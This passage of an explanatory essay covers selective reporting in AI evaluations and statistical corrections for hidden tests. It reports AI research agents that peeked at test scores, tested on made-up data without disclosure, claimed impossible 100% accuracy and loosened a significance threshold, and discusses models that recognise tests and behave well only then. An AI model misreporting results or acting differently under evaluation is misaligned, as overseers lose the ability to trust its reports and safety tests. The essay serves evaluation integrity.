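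After these tests, one model ranked second when it went public, according to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The ranked version was not quite the same as the one people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the organisers wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the ranked version to appeal to human voters.

Nobody outside Meta and Arena knows what the 27 variants scored, so Singh and colleagues could not measure how much Meta had gained. Instead, they submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so two copies of one model would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model,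 both of which Cohere had considered good candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Chance alone would seldom produce a 38-point gap, so at least some of it probably reflected a real difference between the versions.

They also simulated a developer that tests many variants and publishes the best. A summary box in the paper puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants, while the main text and the appendix put it at about 50 points for 20. Both cannot be right for the same simulation, because testing more variants cannot reduce the expected gain. The lower figure fits the appendix better, since the formula there gives a gain of about 51 points for 20 variants with the example spread of 20 points between variants. The higher figure may be left over from an earlier version, since the organisers' criticism refers to a 100-point gain.

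Arena replied that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary and unrelated to its actual data. Its own simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It added that any developer could test private variants, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the organisers, argues that the disputed simulation confused real differences between variants with measurement errors. It also contends that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

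The two sides are fairly close on pure measurement error. For 50 identical copies, the formula used by Singh and colleagues gives about 18 points, and a more exact calculation gives about 14. They mostly disagree about whether choosing the best of many different versions is a distortion at all. With the 20-point spread from the appendix, roughly nine-tenths of the gain would be real, because the chosen variant would actually win more votes, so the organisers are right that most of the simulated gain would not be an error in the winner's score. But a developer with 27 attempts can still overtake a rival that has generally stronger models and only one attempt, and readers of the leaderboard could not tell how many attempts each developer had.

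Private testing also gives developers users' prompts, which they can train on. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and found that increasing the share from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70% raised the win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this benchmark doesn't represent its live voting, because it consists of 500 fixed questions graded by an AI model. The objection is fair about the ranking, but the result illustrates how much a model can gain on a test by training on similar material.

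Arena later changed part of its policy. According to the *Leaderboard Changelog*, since 18 September 2025 it has marked the score of any model it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public release. Those new votes work like a held-out set and deal with the measurement error. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, suggesting a maximum of three. Under its current policy, Arena still allows several private variants, within the limits of its system, and shares their results only with the developer. It doesn't require anyone to publish how many variants were tested.

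The researchers could count Meta's variants only because Meta had put them on a public website. Outsiders have no such way to count the safety tests a developer runs internally.

### When AI agents run the tests

AI agents can now design experiments, write the code and draft the report, so running another hundred configurations may take a team very little of its own time. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether such systems select favourable results after running the experiments. They studied two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. They gave the systems an artificial puzzle, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have memorised the answers.

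Machine-learning researchers normally choose between models by their performance on training and validation data, and use the test data only once, at the end. For each system, Luo and colleagues took five candidate results from each of 20 projects, with the candidates ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and vice versa. A system that ignored the test data would have kept choosing the same candidate.

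Both systems changed their choices when the test scores were swapped so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. Over 200 trials, the share in which Agent Laboratory chose the candidate with the best training and validation results fell from 78.5% to 43.5% after the swap. For The AI Scientist v2, it fell from 82% to 31.5%. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterward. A careful human might also distrust a candidate whose test score is far below its training score, which could explain some of the movement away from the top candidate. Picking the worst one is much harder to justify.

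The cause is the systems' design, which gives their built-in scoring step access to the test results. It can happen without any intention to deceive. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately reported only the more favorable of two performance measures. But they found that both systems sometimes tested on a subset of the data, or on made-up data, without always disclosing this in the paper. In three runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy on a task where the researchers had corrupted enough labels to limit a legitimate score to about 70% or 80%.

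These were only two systems, and AI agents have improved greatly since. More recent studies give a mixed picture. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents given different personas analysed data in different ways, and many of their final reports passed a review of their methods, so someone reading only the finished report can miss a selective search. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two coding agents to choose, among defensible analyses, the result closest to a hypothesis. The estimates barely changed. The share that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, with overlapping margins of error. The first agent changed its verdicts instead, and in one run it relaxed the significance threshold to use a p-value of 0.10. A reader could catch that kind of overstatement from the estimates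 but not from the verdict alone.

Agents can make tests easier to count because their software can log every run. Luo and colleagues asked an AI model to judge whether research projects suffered from selection after the fact, which half of them did. When the model saw only the finished paper, it was right 53.5% of the time, barely better than chance. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 70% of the time.

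## Calculate how much the hidden tests weaken the claim

A reader who knows or can guess the number of looks, m, can use a few short formulas to calculate how much of a published result could be luck. Most of the formulas need only m and the published figure.

### One result out of m

If two models are equally safe, and each comparison has a probability p of showing a gap at least as large as the published one, then m independent comparisons all stay below that gap with probability (1 − p)^m. The global p-value is the chance that at least one reaches it:

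global p = 1 − (1 − p)^m

In a hypothetical example, a developer reports a p-value of 0.03 for its claim that a new model is safer than the old one. If that was the lowest p-value from twelve independent comparisons, the global p-value is 1 − 0.97^12, or about 0.31, and the result is only weak evidence for the claim. If the reported p-value were 0.0001, the global p-value would be only about 0.0012.

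Statisticians call this the Šidák correction. The Bonferroni correction is cruder and multiplies p by m, which gives 36% in the example. Grosso and colleagues explain that the Šidák formula is exact only for independent tests, but the Bonferroni figure is a valid upper limit however the tests are related. The two hardly differ for small p-values. Both can also set a stricter threshold for each test. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% across twelve tests, each p-value must be below 0.05/12, or 0.417%, under Bonferroni and below 1 − 0.95^(1/12), or 0.427%, under Šidák.

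These corrections apply when any one good result out of m could have supported the claim. A developer doesn't need them if it claims its model is below a threshold in all twelve configurations and publishes a passing test for each. If that claim is false, at least one configuration is above the threshold, and that configuration had at most a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% significance level.

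A system card may also make dozens of claims, and a reader may accept a few false ones as long as most are true. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false claims among those that pass. It ranks the N p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest p-value that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/N. The claim with that p-value passes, as do all claims with smaller ones. Suppose the five smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.2. Four claims pass, compared with two under Bonferroni. But the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure requires every p-value, including those from tests that went badly, so an outsider can rarely use it on a developer's selected results.

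Corrections like these are meant for reassuring claims and can do harm when a developer applies them to warnings. If one of twenty tests for dangerous behaviour gives an alarming result with a p-value of 0.01, the Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.20, and the developer could dismiss the result as insignificant. Repeating the test on fresh tasks would be better. For broad searches in physics, Grosso and colleagues similarly recommend following up an anomaly with a targeted test on independent data.

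### Searches over a continuous range

Some choices can't be counted as a definite number of separate tests. For example, a team can set the randomness of a model's answers to any value within a range, and a thousand neighbouring settings don't count as a thousand independent tests. Physicists have the same difficulty when they search for a particle of unknown mass.

Gross and Vitells solved it with a result from Robert Davies. A graph of the strength of the evidence at each mass is a wavy line. If the line exceeds some high level anywhere, it either starts above that level at the left-hand edge or crosses it going up at least once. The global p-value is therefore at most the local p-value plus the expected number of upward crossings.

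Crossings of a very high level are so rare that estimating a 5σ result directly takes about ten million simulated experiments. Crossings of a low level are common, and Davies had worked out how their number falls as the level rises. Gross and Vitells could therefore count crossings of a low level in just 100 simulations without a signal and extrapolate. In their example the line crossed the low level 4.34 times on average, which implied an effective number of independent search regions, N, of 5.58. For a search that fits one signal strength at each mass, the trial factor is then

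global p / local p ≈ 1 + 1.25 × N × Z

where Z is the local significance in standard deviations. That gives a trial factor of about 22 at 3σ and 36 at 5σ. It grows with the significance because the search does more than try several regions. It also slides the mass to the best spot within each region, and this matters more for extreme results. When Gross and Vitells compared their predictions with about a million simulations, the agreement was excellent for strong signals.

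This formula assumes that the evidence follows a particular distribution, so an AI developer shouldn't simply put its own numbers into it. The developer can still use the underlying idea, which is to repeat the whole search on data where any difference is due to chance. If it has two models' answers to the same prompts, it can randomly swap the labels "old" and "new" on each pair, repeat every comparison it originally made, and note the smallest p-value. After several thousand rounds, the global p-value is the share of rounds whose smallest p-value is at least as small as the published one. This method automatically accounts for overlap between the comparisons, but outsiders can't use it without the models' answers.

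Physicists can disagree about how large a correction someone else's search needs. *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar with Mass around 151 GeV"* (2021) re-examines a claimed new particle. The original analysis used a trial factor of 5. A rule of thumb gave 14, and simulations gave about 12, which puts the global significance at about 3.5σ. A factor of 5 would have given about 3.7σ, so the choice makes little difference at this strength. The comment also argues that the correction should include every test the physicists would have run if the data had been different, which is Gelman and Loken's point about forking paths. It acknowledges that nobody outside the original team can know what those tests were.

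### A clean run

The calculation for a claim of no failures starts with the number of trials, n. If the model's true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)^n. At a failure rate of 1%, 300 trials produce no failures about 5% of the time (0.99^300).

Medicine has a shortcut based on the same arithmetic, called the "rule of three". After n operations without a given complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*). After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit for the failure rate is therefore about 1%.

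Suppose a developer runs ten such evaluations on a model that fails 1% of the time, and publishes a clean one if it gets one. The chance of at least one clean run is 1 − (1 − 0.049)^10, or about 40%. To bring this back to 5%, each run must have only a 0.51% chance of being clean, which takes about 525 trials per run. The number of trials needed per run rises slowly with the number of runs, and a hundred runs would need about 754 trials each.

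The same adjustment applies to the rule of three. If the published run of n trials was the best of m runs, the upper limit is about (3 + ln m)/n, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a clean run of 300 trials chosen from ten, the limit is about 1.8%. If the developer had published all ten runs and all had been clean, a reader could have pooled the 3,000 trials and calculated a limit of 0.1%.

For rarer failures, even a single run with no unreported tests may show very little. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would give none on this set 59% of the time. With a second, hidden run on 520 new prompts, the chance that at least one run would produce no harmful answers is 84%. Kaur calculates that a single run would need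 2,995 prompts to reduce the chance of such a result to 5%.

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one variant will tend to refuse the others. To account for this, statisticians divide the number of prompts by a design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 300 prompts carry about as much information as 88 independent ones. A model that fails 1% of the time would then pass all 300 about 41% of the time, rather than the 5% expected if the prompts were independent. As Kaur notes, putting the reduced number into the formula is only an approximation, but this kind of correlation always makes a clean run more likely.

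Grosso and colleagues describe "e-values" for teams that stop a test when they like the results. E-values remain valid however often someone checks them. One version works like a bet against the idea that the failure rate is at least 1%. The bettor starts with one dollar. Each clean answer multiplies the money by 0.995/0.99, and each failure halves it (these factors compare a failure rate of 0.5% with one of 1%). If the failure rate is 1% or more, the bettor has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 dollars, however long the test runs. A run without failures needs 595 answers to get there, about twice as many as a test of the 1% rate with a fixed number of answers, but the bettor can recover from an occasional failure.

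This protects against stopping at a convenient moment but not against hidden runs. If a team makes twelve such bets, the average of the twelve sums still stays within the 5% limit, even when the runs overlap. A developer that reports only the largest sum should therefore divide it by twelve.

### The lowest of twenty rates

If a model breaks the rules on 3% of prompts and a team runs tests of 500 prompts each, the measured rate has a standard deviation of √(0.03 × 0.97 / 500), or about 0.76 percentage points.

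The lowest of several numbers drawn from a bell curve falls, on average, 0.56 standard deviations below the mean for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. If the true rate is 3% and the standard deviation is 0.76 percentage points, the lowest of twenty independent rates will average about 3 − 1.87 × 0.76, or 1.6%. The exact calculation gives 1.7%, because rates this close to zero don't quite follow a bell curve. A team that published only its lowest result could therefore report little more than half the true rate without altering any measurements.

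Twenty runs on the same model are seldom independent, because they may share prompts or a grader. The error in each measurement then has one part that all the runs share and another that is its own. The shared part moves every rate up or down together, so the team gains nothing from it by choosing. If the measurements have a correlation of ρ, then

expected lowest rate = true rate − c × standard deviation × √(1 − ρ)

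With a correlation of 0.75, the last factor is one half. Choosing the lowest of twenty then lowers the rate by about 0.7 points instead of 1.4, to about 2.3% on average.

That is roughly the reduction a team would get from three or four independent runs. The effective number of looks is the number of independent looks that would produce the same inflation as a set of correlated ones. It depends on what the reader is asking. For the same twenty runs, the chance that at least one passes a 5% significance test by luck is about 22%, which is what five independent looks would give. At a significance level of 0.1%, the twenty runs behave like about nine independent looks. Correlated errors of this kind resemble each other less at the extremes, so a developer correcting a very small p-value can't use an effective number calculated for a larger one.

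Overlap can therefore help or hurt the developer's case. A published run is weaker evidence than its size suggests if its prompts resemble each other, but hiding other runs does less damage than their number suggests if they resemble the published one.

A raw count of results can exaggerate how much luck inflated the best one. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied the results of 173 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks. Two systems tied for first with 79.2%. If all 173 had been equally good, with independent errors, luck would have placed the best score about five points above the system's true ability. Xu and colleagues estimate the actual inflation at 0.9 points. It is smaller because many of the systems are clearly weaker than the leaders and have almost no chance of winning by luck, and because systems tested on the same tasks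 share some of their luck.

To estimate how much the top score was inflated, they repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks, ranked the systems again and recorded how far each winner's score on those tasks exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled the average down to match the size of the full set. Across 14 benchmarks, the top score was inflated by 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the correction, they chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. These benchmarks tested ability, so the highest score won, but the procedure works just as well for the lowest rate of harmful answers. It requires every contender's results on every task.

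Even inflation of less than a point can matter when competitors' scores are close. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation.

### Choosing between versions that really differ

When a developer chooses between versions of a model, some of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a formula that separates the two parts. Let s be the standard deviation of the versions' true rates and e the standard deviation of the measurement noise that they don't share. The fraction of the winner's measured lead over the average version that is real is then

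s² / (s² + e²)

Suppose a developer trains five versions that give harmful answers 10% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between them. It tests each on a separate set of 500 prompts, which adds sampling error with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The measured rates then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 1.3²), or 2.4 points, and the lowest of the five averages about 7.2%. About 69% of that 2.8-point lead reflects a true difference between versions, so the true rate of the version with the lowest score averages about 8.1%, which is 0.9 points higher than the published figure.

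If the five versions had been identical, the lowest measured rate would have averaged about 8.4%, 1.6 points below the true rate of 10%. Real differences between versions increase the best version's lead but reduce the error in its measured rate. Attributing the whole gap between 7.2% and 10% to luck would therefore be unfair to the developer.

Hu and Tang tested their model on AI systems that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the rewrite that scored best. With 16 test questions, the changes adopted in the first round looked an average of 9.1 points better than they were, and the model had predicted 9.0. With 256 questions, the average gap was 0.1 points and the prediction was 1.3. Predictions for individual tasks and systems were sometimes off by several points. The formula also applies only to fresh questions. When the systems kept reusing the same 16 questions, their final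 scores exceeded their accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points when they reused 256.

A developer with spare test questions can avoid much of this arithmetic by using them to test the winner again. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a way to get more out of a limited supply of questions. The developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and splits a separate pool of questions in two. The first part determines how much weight each candidate gets, and the second measures how well the weighted choice performs. The developer repeats this with many splits and averages the results. The average estimates how well the selection procedure does on fresh questions, which is a better guide to future performance than the score of the candidate that happened to win.

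Reusing data in rotation only partly solves the problem. In a common variant, a team divides its data into five parts, makes its choice on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Hein and colleagues found that this left the p-values too small, especially for large flukes, which tend to show up in several parts at once and influence the choice each time. Shyamsundar, Smith and Szewc, in *Unaccounted-for look-elsewhere effect in k-fold cross adaptive anomaly searches*, found the same in 100,000 simulated experiments. Each part used as a test also helps to make the choices tested on the other parts. Using completely separate data for choosing and testing avoids this, but splitting a fixed supply leaves less data for each step and makes real effects harder to detect.

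### What one published pass is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how much more confident a published result should make a reader that a model is safe, which a p-value does not. It is the probability of the result if the model is safe, divided by the probability of the same result if the model is unsafe. The reader multiplies their starting odds that the model is safe by this ratio to get the new odds.

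In a hypothetical test, 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones pass. One pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. A reader who began at even odds should now think the model 83% likely to be safe.

If the developer gave the model five independent tries and would have published any pass, the reader learns only that the model passed at least once. A safe model is almost certain to do so (1 − 0.05^5), and an unsafe one does so 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5). The ratio of these probabilities drops to about 1.5, and the reader should be only 60% confident that the model is safe.

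If the developer publishes all five tries and the model passed each one, the ratio is 4.75^5, or more than 2,400. If the model passed three and failed two, the ratio is (0.95^3 × 0.05^2) / (0.2^3 × 0.8^2), or about 0.42, which is evidence that the model is unsafe. If the developer had published only one of the three passes, the result would have looked like evidence of safety.

The figure of 2,400 depends heavily on the five tries being independent. Suppose 5% of unsafe models recognise the test and always pass, while the others pass about 16% of the time, which keeps the overall rate for unsafe models at 20%. About 5% of unsafe models and 77% of safe ones then pass all five tries, so the ratio is about 15. If only 1% of unsafe models recognise the test, the ratio is still only about 75. In the 5% case, no number of passes can raise the ratio above 20, because those models pass every time.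 Kaur makes a similar argument about models that adopt one strategy whenever they detect a test. All the results then depend on that strategy, so the tests together can show no more than the strategy reveals.

At the other extreme, if the five tries always give the same result as each other, they provide no more evidence than one try, and the ratio is 4.75 whether the developer publishes one of them or all five.

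Kaur also uses likelihood ratios to compare kinds of testing. If a team of attackers breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed campaign raises the odds that a model is safe ninefold. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to raise the odds that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by as much. But if the attackers also break 85% of safe models, a failed campaign raises the odds only 1.5-fold. So even when attackers usually break unsafe models, a failed attack is reassuring only if they usually fail against safe ones. Developers can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by attacking a model that they know has the dangerous ability, but Kaur finds that almost none report it.

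The ratio needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur calculates that a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a ratio of 100. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts when distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and about 92,000 when distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005%.

### How many hidden looks would undo the claim?

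All of this assumes that the reader knows m, and usually only the developer does. The calculation can be turned round to find how many looks a result could survive. Setting the global p-value at 5% and solving for m gives

break-even m = ln(0.95) / ln(1 − p)

or about 0.05/p when p is small. For a published p-value of 0.03 the answer is 1.7, so a single hidden look is enough to undo the claim. A p-value of 0.001 survives 51 looks. The Higgs excess would survive about 30 million.

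The same method works for clean runs. The table below applies it to the claim that a model fails less than 1% of the time. The last column includes the published run.

| Clean trials in the published run | Chance of a clean run if the model fails 1% of the time | Independent runs the claim can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.9% | 1 |
| 500 | 0.66% | 7 |
| 700 | 0.088% | 58 |
| 1,000 | 0.0043% | 1,188 |

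With a little more than three times as many trials, a claim that one hidden run could undo would survive more than a thousand of them. A developer can therefore avoid arguing about its unpublished tests by running a larger test. The break-even count assumes that the runs are independent, so the claim can survive more hidden runs if they overlap heavily with the published one.

A high break-even count protects a claim only against the possibility that the published results were lucky. If a developer claims that no test of its model found sabotage, one confirmed case in an unpublished test makes the claim false, no matter how many clean trials the developer has published.

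Rosenthal had a similar idea in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*. His method starts from each study's Z score, which expresses its result as a number of standard deviations from zero. Adding the scores and dividing by the square root of the number of studies gives a combined score, which passes a one-sided 5% test if it exceeds 1.645. The "fail-safe number" is how many filed studies, with an average score of zero, would pull the combined score down to that line. For k published studies it is

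fail-safe number = (sum of the Z scores)² / 2.71 − k

Critics have long objected to the assumption that the unpublished studies average zero. If researchers left them unpublished because the results were disappointing, their average should be below zero, and fewer of them are needed to overturn the conclusion.

Suppose a field has published ten studies with an average Z score of 2.06. The fail-safe number is 147, meaning that it would take 147 unpublished studies with an average score of zero to undo the conclusion. But 200 studies of an effect that doesn't exist would be expected to produce the same published record. Ten would pass the significance test by luck, with an average score of 2.06, and the other 190 would go unpublished. Those 190 would average about −0.11, and with that average, 62 unpublished studies are enough to undo the conclusion.

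The break-even count avoids this error because it assumes that the developer published its best result. It is the number of attempts that would make the single best result unremarkable, whereas Rosenthal asked how many disappointing studies would dilute a combined result. The break-even count usually suits a system card better, because system cards often give one figure for each evaluation. Rosenthal's question also applies when a developer combines several evaluations into one conclusion.

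### What no correction can repair

These formulas account for luck and selection, but they assume the test measures the right thing. If a grader misses a certain kind of harmful answer, every run will look safer than it should. A multiple-choice test of virology may be a poor guide to what a model could help someone do in a laboratory. Publishing all m results, or multiplying a p-value by m, fixes neither problem.

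Test prompts may also differ from the requests a model will receive in use. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of prompts places no upper limit on the rate of harm on another unless there is reason to think the two sets are alike. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real requests to chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. This gap may matter less than it seems, since the real requests came mostly from ordinary users and the benchmarks imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

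The problem is harder if a model can detect when it is being tested. If it behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, its failure rate in tests is weak evidence of its failure rate in use, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of the test rate more precise. New prompts don't help if the model detects that those are tests too. Comparing the model with one known to be dangerous can also mislead, because the dangerous model may fail a test that the new one detects and passes.

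## Estimate what is missing when no count is given

A break-even count shows how many hidden runs there could be before a claim no longer holds, but not how many there were. If the developer doesn't disclose that number, the reader has to estimate it. In a few fields, researchers have recovered hidden results and measured what share was missing. Statisticians have also identified patterns that missing results leave in the published ones, but their methods need more data than a system card usually contains.

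### What the drug regulator had on file

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use to support its application. It must say in advance how it will analyse each trial, and later submit the results. The FDA's files therefore include trials that were never published. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used these files to check the published record on 12 antidepressants.

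The FDA had records of 74 trials with 12,564 patients. It judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 went unpublished, 11 were published in a way that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result, and three were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, compared with 51% of all the trials in the FDA's files.

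The drugs' average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, which included the hidden trials. Selective reporting therefore inflated the advantage by about a third overall, and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

Counting the missing trials would have revealed only part of the problem. In the 11 trials published as positive, the outcome the researchers had promised to analyse showed no significant benefit. Turner and colleagues found that nine of the articles omitted that outcome and the other two emphasised a more favourable one over it. An AI developer could likewise publish an evaluation but change the measure it reports.

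Psychology has a similar gap. Some of its journals accept a study before anyone knows the result and promise to publish it either way. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues in which 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported a positive result, while 44% of 71 papers published under this guarantee did. Some of the difference may be because researchers choose the guarantee for their riskier ideas.

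### Tests that authors hope will find nothing

A developer testing for sabotage hopes to find none, whereas the makers of antidepressants hoped to find an effect. Economists are often in the developer's position. In a trial of a job-training scheme, for example, they check that people who got a place and people who didn't had similar ages and incomes beforehand. A significant difference casts doubt on the whole study. *Examining Selection Pressures in the Publication Process*, by Snyder and Zhuo, calls such checks "sniff tests" and collects 29,776 of them from 893 economics articles.

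The method relies on how p-values behave when there is nothing to find. Chance then produces a p-value below 0.05 in 5% of tests, one between 0.05 and 0.10 in another 5%, and so on up to 1. If the studies are sound and nobody has removed any results, a large collection of p-values from such tests should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is true for studies of any size, so researchers can pool tests on unrelated subjects. Real faults add p-values near zero, and hiding unwelcome results removes small p-values.

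Because the two can cancel out, Snyder and Zhuo concentrated on balance tests in randomised trials, like the check on the job-training scheme. If a lottery decides who gets a place, the two groups differ only by chance, so real faults should be rare. They excluded trials in which the researchers might have redrawn the lottery until the groups matched, because redrawing also reduces the number of small p-values without hiding anything. This left about 2,950 tests.

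The three lowest bands, each 0.05 wide, held 4.6%, 2.5% and 3.3% of the p-values instead of the expected 5% each. The next band held 5.4%, which is about what was expected. Just over 10% of the p-values were below 0.15, instead of the expected 15%.

To turn this gap into a removal rate, imagine 1,000 tests, of which 150 should have p-values below 0.15. If authors reworked some of these tests until the p-values rose above 0.15, all 1,000 would still be in print, and about 46 of the 150 must have moved, or 30.8%. If the tests disappeared altogether, the total would have shrunk too, and about 52 must have gone, or 34.4%. Snyder and Zhuo therefore conclude that the publication process removed about a third of the significant balance tests. (In an earlier working paper, Snyder and Zhuo (2018), in *Sniff Tests in Economics*, had put the figure at 45%.)

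The lower estimate has a wide margin of error, plausibly from about 15% to 46%. "Significant" here means a p-value below 0.15, and very little is missing from the band below 0.05, which would concern most researchers more. A few botched lotteries might have replaced results missing from that band, but the data can't confirm this.

The other sniff tests, such as checks for trends that began before a policy did, were harder to interpret because nobody knows how many of those studies had real faults. About 17% of their p-values were below 0.15, more than the expected 15%, so this share alone gives no sign that any were missing. But if authors and journals removed these tests at the same rate as balance tests, at least 40% of the significant ones must have reflected real faults. Safety evaluations resemble these studies because AI models do have faults, so a system card could contain a fair number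 of bad results even if its authors had left out many others.

### Side effects in drug trials

The closest parallel in medicine is the reporting of side effects, where inverse publication bias makes drugs look safer. Xing and colleagues cite an earlier study in which results showing no evidence of side effects were 78% more likely to be included in a pooled analysis than results showing such evidence.

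Xing and colleagues found the bias in roughly one in seven of the 277 collections of drug-safety trials they searched, but it is hard to detect. The two statistical tests they used disagreed about 43 collections. When two researchers judged graphs of the same data by eye, one saw severe bias in 40 collections and the other in 19, and they agreed on only eight. Half of the collections contained 13 trials or fewer, which gives any test little power, so Xing and colleagues expect the true share of biased collections to be higher.

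Xu, Fan and Furuya-Kanamori (2024), in *Harm effects in non-registered versus registered randomized controlled trials of medications*, looked instead at whether researchers had entered their trials in a public register before starting. They compared trials matched on drug, dose, length of treatment and several other features. If trials registered in advance found that a drug doubled the odds of a side effect, unregistered trials would on average have found an increase of only 64%. Trials registered after they had begun would have found an increase of 50%, so registering late seemed to be no better than not registering at all.

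These results could mean that researchers hide harms, but careful teams may also be more likely both to register a trial and to look hard for side effects. Trials in Europe and North America showed no significant gap, possibly because researchers there follow stricter reporting guidelines. The two studies also used the same dataset, so their agreement is weaker support than if they had used separate data.

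### Gaps in the p-values

Snyder and Zhuo's method needs hundreds of p-values from tests in which there was nothing to find. System cards rarely report p-values or standard errors, which measure how far chance is likely to move a result. A reader can calculate both if the card gives the number of failures and the number of prompts.

Some developers also publish confidence intervals. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on the safety of a coding model, gives 95% intervals for its tests of chemical and biological risks. These come from drawing random samples of the questions and of the model's answers a thousand times and measuring how much the average score varied. Dividing half the width of such an interval by 1.96 gives the approximate standard error.

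Tests where no real difference exists are harder to find, because a new model usually does differ from the old one. One exception might be a comparison between two products that share a model, such as Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. On tasks where the safeguards never intervene, any difference between them is due to chance, so the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. But a card will contain few such comparisons.

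A "caliper test" avoids this requirement. It compares the number of results just above and just below a significance threshold, which should be similar. An excess on the side researchers prefer suggests that they have pushed results across the threshold. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) applied the test to studies of pupils during the pandemic and found only weak signs of an excess, and only when it counted results fairly far from the threshold. The researchers also tried to examine the distribution of the p-values but had to give up because half of the samples had 50,000 or more pupils, so nearly every p-value was practically zero regardless of what anyone had hidden. Large automated evaluations of AI models would cause the same problem.

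### Funnel plots

A funnel plot has one dot for each study, with the estimated effect along the bottom and the study's precision up the side. Large studies cluster around the true effect at the top and small ones scatter widely at the bottom, so the dots form an upside-down funnel. If researchers hold back small studies with unwelcome results, one bottom corner will be empty. For side effects, this is the corner where the most harmful results should be.

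Egger's test measures how lopsided the funnel is. It divides each estimate by its standard error to get a standardised effect, then plots that against the study's precision, which is one divided by the standard error. Without bias, the best-fitting straight line should pass through zero, because a study with almost no precision should on average find almost no standardised effect. A line that clearly misses zero suggests that studies are missing.

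The antidepressant trials can be used to test this method because we know which trials are missing. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* presents funnel plots of the published results for the 12 drugs, and none of them looks lopsided, although 23 of the 74 trials were missing. One reason may be that the missing trials were almost as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153, and a funnel plot mainly reveals gaps among the smallest studies. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) simulated 300 studies and removed 118 of them by a rule that favoured some results over others. Egger's test on the rest gave a p-value of 0.21, which most readers would take as no sign of bias.

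A funnel plot can also look lopsided when nothing is missing, because small studies may differ from large ones in other ways. This would be a serious problem with AI evaluations, because the small ones often consist of elaborate tasks that take a model hours, while the large ones are often automated sets of short prompts. A model may well do worse on one kind than on the other. In any case, a funnel plot needs many estimates of the same quantity from tests of different sizes, and a system card typically gives only one.

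### Selection models

A selection model estimates how much more likely some results are to be published than others. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, begin with all the studies that researchers have carried out, published or not. Each measures a true effect with some random error, and its chance of publication depends on the result, x. For any given true effect,

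share of published studies with result x ∝ p(x) × share of all studies with result x

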